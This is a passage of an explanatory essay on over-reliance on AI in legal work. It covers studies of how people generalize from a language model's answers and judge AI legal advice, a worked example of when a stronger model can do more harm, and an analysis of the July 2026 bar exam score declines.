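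The committee set no fixed amount of checking. In words that Vaquill quotes, the right level "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (GAI is generative AI). A bar exam score such as GPT-4's 298 is of little use to a lawyer deciding how closely to check a tool's citations, because it doesn't show whether the tool searches a real database or how often its citations have turned out to be wrong.

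### What people expect after one good answer

Researchers have to ask people what they expect of a model, because court records show only what people did. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan ran a large survey on how people generalize from one answer to the next.

Each participant saw a test question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers never named a model. They collected 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 sets of test tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

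Most participants did not change their estimate at all when the two questions were picked at random. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to choose more such pairs.

Where people did generalize, they were often wrong. Participants who saw a right answer to a question about Hume's theory of morality raised their expectations for another question about ethics. That question asked who had done something clearly wrong, a character who stabbed a man in the heart or one who took away his son's games as a punishment. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, answered the Hume question correctly but got the other one wrong. The inference would have been safe with a student, because a person who can explain Hume can answer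 both.

Hearing that GPT-4 passed the bar exam would probably change people's expectations of its legal work more than their expectations of unrelated tasks, because legal exams and legal work look closely related. Wrong answers also seem to affect people's estimates more than right ones, but advertisements normally show only the right ones. The researchers' model predicted a 46% chance that a person would change an estimate after seeing a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one.

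### Why a stronger model can do more harm

Suppose a small law office has 100 questions, 50 simple look-ups and 50 about contracts. Model A gets every look-up right and every contract question wrong. The office soon notices and uses it only for look-ups. Model B also gets every look-up right, and 30 of the contract questions. The office sees a few good contract answers and starts using Model B for everything.

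Count 1 point for each right answer the office uses and subtract c points for each wrong one. Model A earns 50, and Model B earns

80 − 20c.

Model B is better as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 points. If the penalty is 10 points, because a bad clause can lose a client, Model B's total is −120. Model B is at least as good as Model A on every question, but the office would still have been better off with Model A, solely because of where it chose to use Model B.

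Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers, using

ℓ = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Here y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's estimate of the chance that it would be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. As in an exam with a penalty for wrong answers, using the model makes sense only when b is above α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. The researchers then divided each total by the highest total possible for that model, so that a perfect match scores 1.

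| Model | Threshold 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scores best of the eight models at a threshold of 50% but worst at 99%, where the small Alpaca model ranks first. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

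The last column supports only a tentative conclusion. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca there is only 0.013, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and GPT-4 still leads at a threshold of 90%. The estimates of b also come from the researchers' predictive model, not directly from people. Because wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, the score at 99% almost entirely measures how well people foresee a model's mistakes and hardly reflects how many it makes. GPT-4 could come last on this measure and still cause fewer errors in use than Alpaca, because it is right so much more often.

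The logic of the law-office example is sound, and the survey is decent evidence that people generalize badly from one answer to another. The evidence that GPT-4 was the riskier choice is weak. The models are also old, and the researchers note that people may learn over time what models can do.

In their survey, Vafa and colleagues showed people one answer at a time and left generalization from several answers to later research. An exam result, by contrast, summarizes hundreds of answers at once, using a familiar standard for judging people.

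### Whose legal advice people would act on

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) describes another experiment, in which members of the public read legal problems and advice on each, some of it from GPT-4o and some from lawyers in the UK. Participants rated their willingness to act on the advice from 1 to 9. The researchers chose problems in traffic, planning and property law because people had said they were likely to use a language model for them.

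Overall, lay people in the study could tell the model's advice from a lawyer's but still favored the model's.

Lay people's preference for AI advice is a mistake only if the advice is worse. Law professors, who are qualified to judge, also preferred the models' answers when they compared anonymous answers to contracts questions. But lay people lack the means to notice when a well-written answer is wrong.

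The researchers identified the author of each piece of advice to only half the participants. The others might have guessed, but any preference they showed is more likely to have come from the writing than from the model's reputation or the marketing of its exam scores.

Polished writing influenced Schwartz too, if his account is true. He said the fake cases had captions, judges from the right courts, and detailed facts and analysis that "sounded authentic". Castel agreed that they had some superficial traits of real decisions, though he thought a careful reader would have recognized them as fake. ChatGPT's tone probably made the problem worse, since Yaneva and colleagues found that it sounded just as confident when it got medical questions wrong.

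### Testing the exam claim itself

Neither of these experiments varied whether people had heard about a model's exam results. To test the effect of the marketing, researchers could randomly assign participants to hear that a model scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, that it beat about two-thirds of July candidates, or nothing about its score. Everyone would then get the same legal answers from the model, some of them wrong, and decide which to follow.

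The wrong answers are essential because the exam claim would have caused over-reliance only if it made people follow more bad advice. If it made them follow more good advice and no more bad advice, it would have helped them. A questionnaire about trust couldn't distinguish between these outcomes.

The closest thing to direct evidence is the headline in which the law firm Fisher Phillips treated a bar exam pass as proof that CoCounsel was reliable. Someone at the firm believed this, or at least expected clients to. But the firm was advertising its own purchase, and we can't tell from the headline how closely its lawyers checked the tool's work.

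### The July 2026 bar exam

Some law professors suspect that over-reliance on AI has begun to hurt students. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026) reports that the average score on the MBE, the bar exam's multiple-choice half, fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, even though the 2026 group had entered law school with higher LSAT scores and college grades.

Fewer than half of the candidates passed the California bar exam. Sky News Arabia's *هل الذكاء الاصطناعي السبب.. رسوب نصف المتقدمين لامتحان مزاولة المحاماة بكاليفورنيا* called it the state's lowest overall pass rate since 2018 (this must mean for July exams, since February rates are usually lower) and reported that some law professors partly blamed over-reliance on AI.

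A student who has ChatGPT summarize every case may never learn the rules well enough to recall them in an exam. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame who follows bar exam results, described this possibility to Reuters but cautioned that it was too early to tell. He also suggested that some students may have struggled with the time limit because law schools tend to be more generous than bar examiners with extra time and other accommodations.

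In California, much of the fall has a duller cause. NCBE's figures give separate pass rates for first-timers and for repeaters. From these one can work out the share of repeaters, r. For July 2026,

65(1 − r) + 14r = 48,

so r is about a third.

| California | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall pass rate | 55% | 48% |
| First-timers who passed | 70% | 65% |
| Repeaters who passed | 12% | 14% |
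| Candidates | 7,362 | 7,942 |
| Repeaters, as a share of candidates | about 26% | about 33% |

If repeaters had still made up 26% of candidates in 2026, about 52% would have passed. The larger share of repeaters therefore accounts for roughly half of the seven-point drop.

There were probably more repeaters because of an unusual exam in February 2025. California launched its own test that month, and the launch went so badly that the state's supreme court allowed a scoring adjustment. ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026) reports that 64% passed, compared with 31% a year later. The rate among repeaters fell from 62.2% to 23.1%, according to the State Bar of California's *State Bar Announces February 2026 Bar Exam Results* (2026). Many people who would normally have had to try again in July 2025 had therefore already passed, which was not the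 case in 2026. An adjustment also allowed 41 more people to pass in July 2025, raising that exam's pass rate by about half a point.

That leaves the five-point fall among California's first-timers and the 1.7-point fall in the national MBE average. A change in who takes the MBE can't explain much of the national fall. Several states had switched to the new NextGen exam, and the number of MBE candidates dropped by 2,487. Those missing candidates would have needed an average of about 173, far above GPT-4's 158, for their departure alone to cause the fall. Repeaters score about 16 points lower than first-timers, so California's extra repeaters could account for perhaps a quarter of a point.

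So something else lowered the scores, and AI is one candidate. The timing partly fits, since most people who graduated in 2026 started law school in 2023 and were the first class to have ChatGPT throughout. But the class before them had it for all except the first few months, and *State Bar Announces July 2025 Bar Exam Results* (State Bar of California, 2025) shows that California's July pass rate rose from 51.5% in 2023 to 53.8% in 2024 and 54.8% in 2025. If AI gradually damages students' knowledge, it is odd that the damage appeared all at once. California's rate was also at least this low in 2018, four years before ChatGPT existed.

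First-time bar pass rates rose in five of the six states that switched to the NextGen exam and fell only in Missouri. Oregon's rate went from 79% to 90%, and Maryland's from 76% to 85%. NextGen is a different test with a different pass mark, so the rise doesn't show that these students knew more law. But they had the same AI tools as students elsewhere, so the rise is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has left a whole generation of graduates less able.

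State pass rates are of little further use on this question because they don't record who used AI or how. Law schools could ask students how they studied and match the answers to their bar results, adjusting for LSAT scores and grades. They would also need to separate students who had a model explain a difficult rule from those who had it write their outlines, since the two habits could easily have opposite effects.
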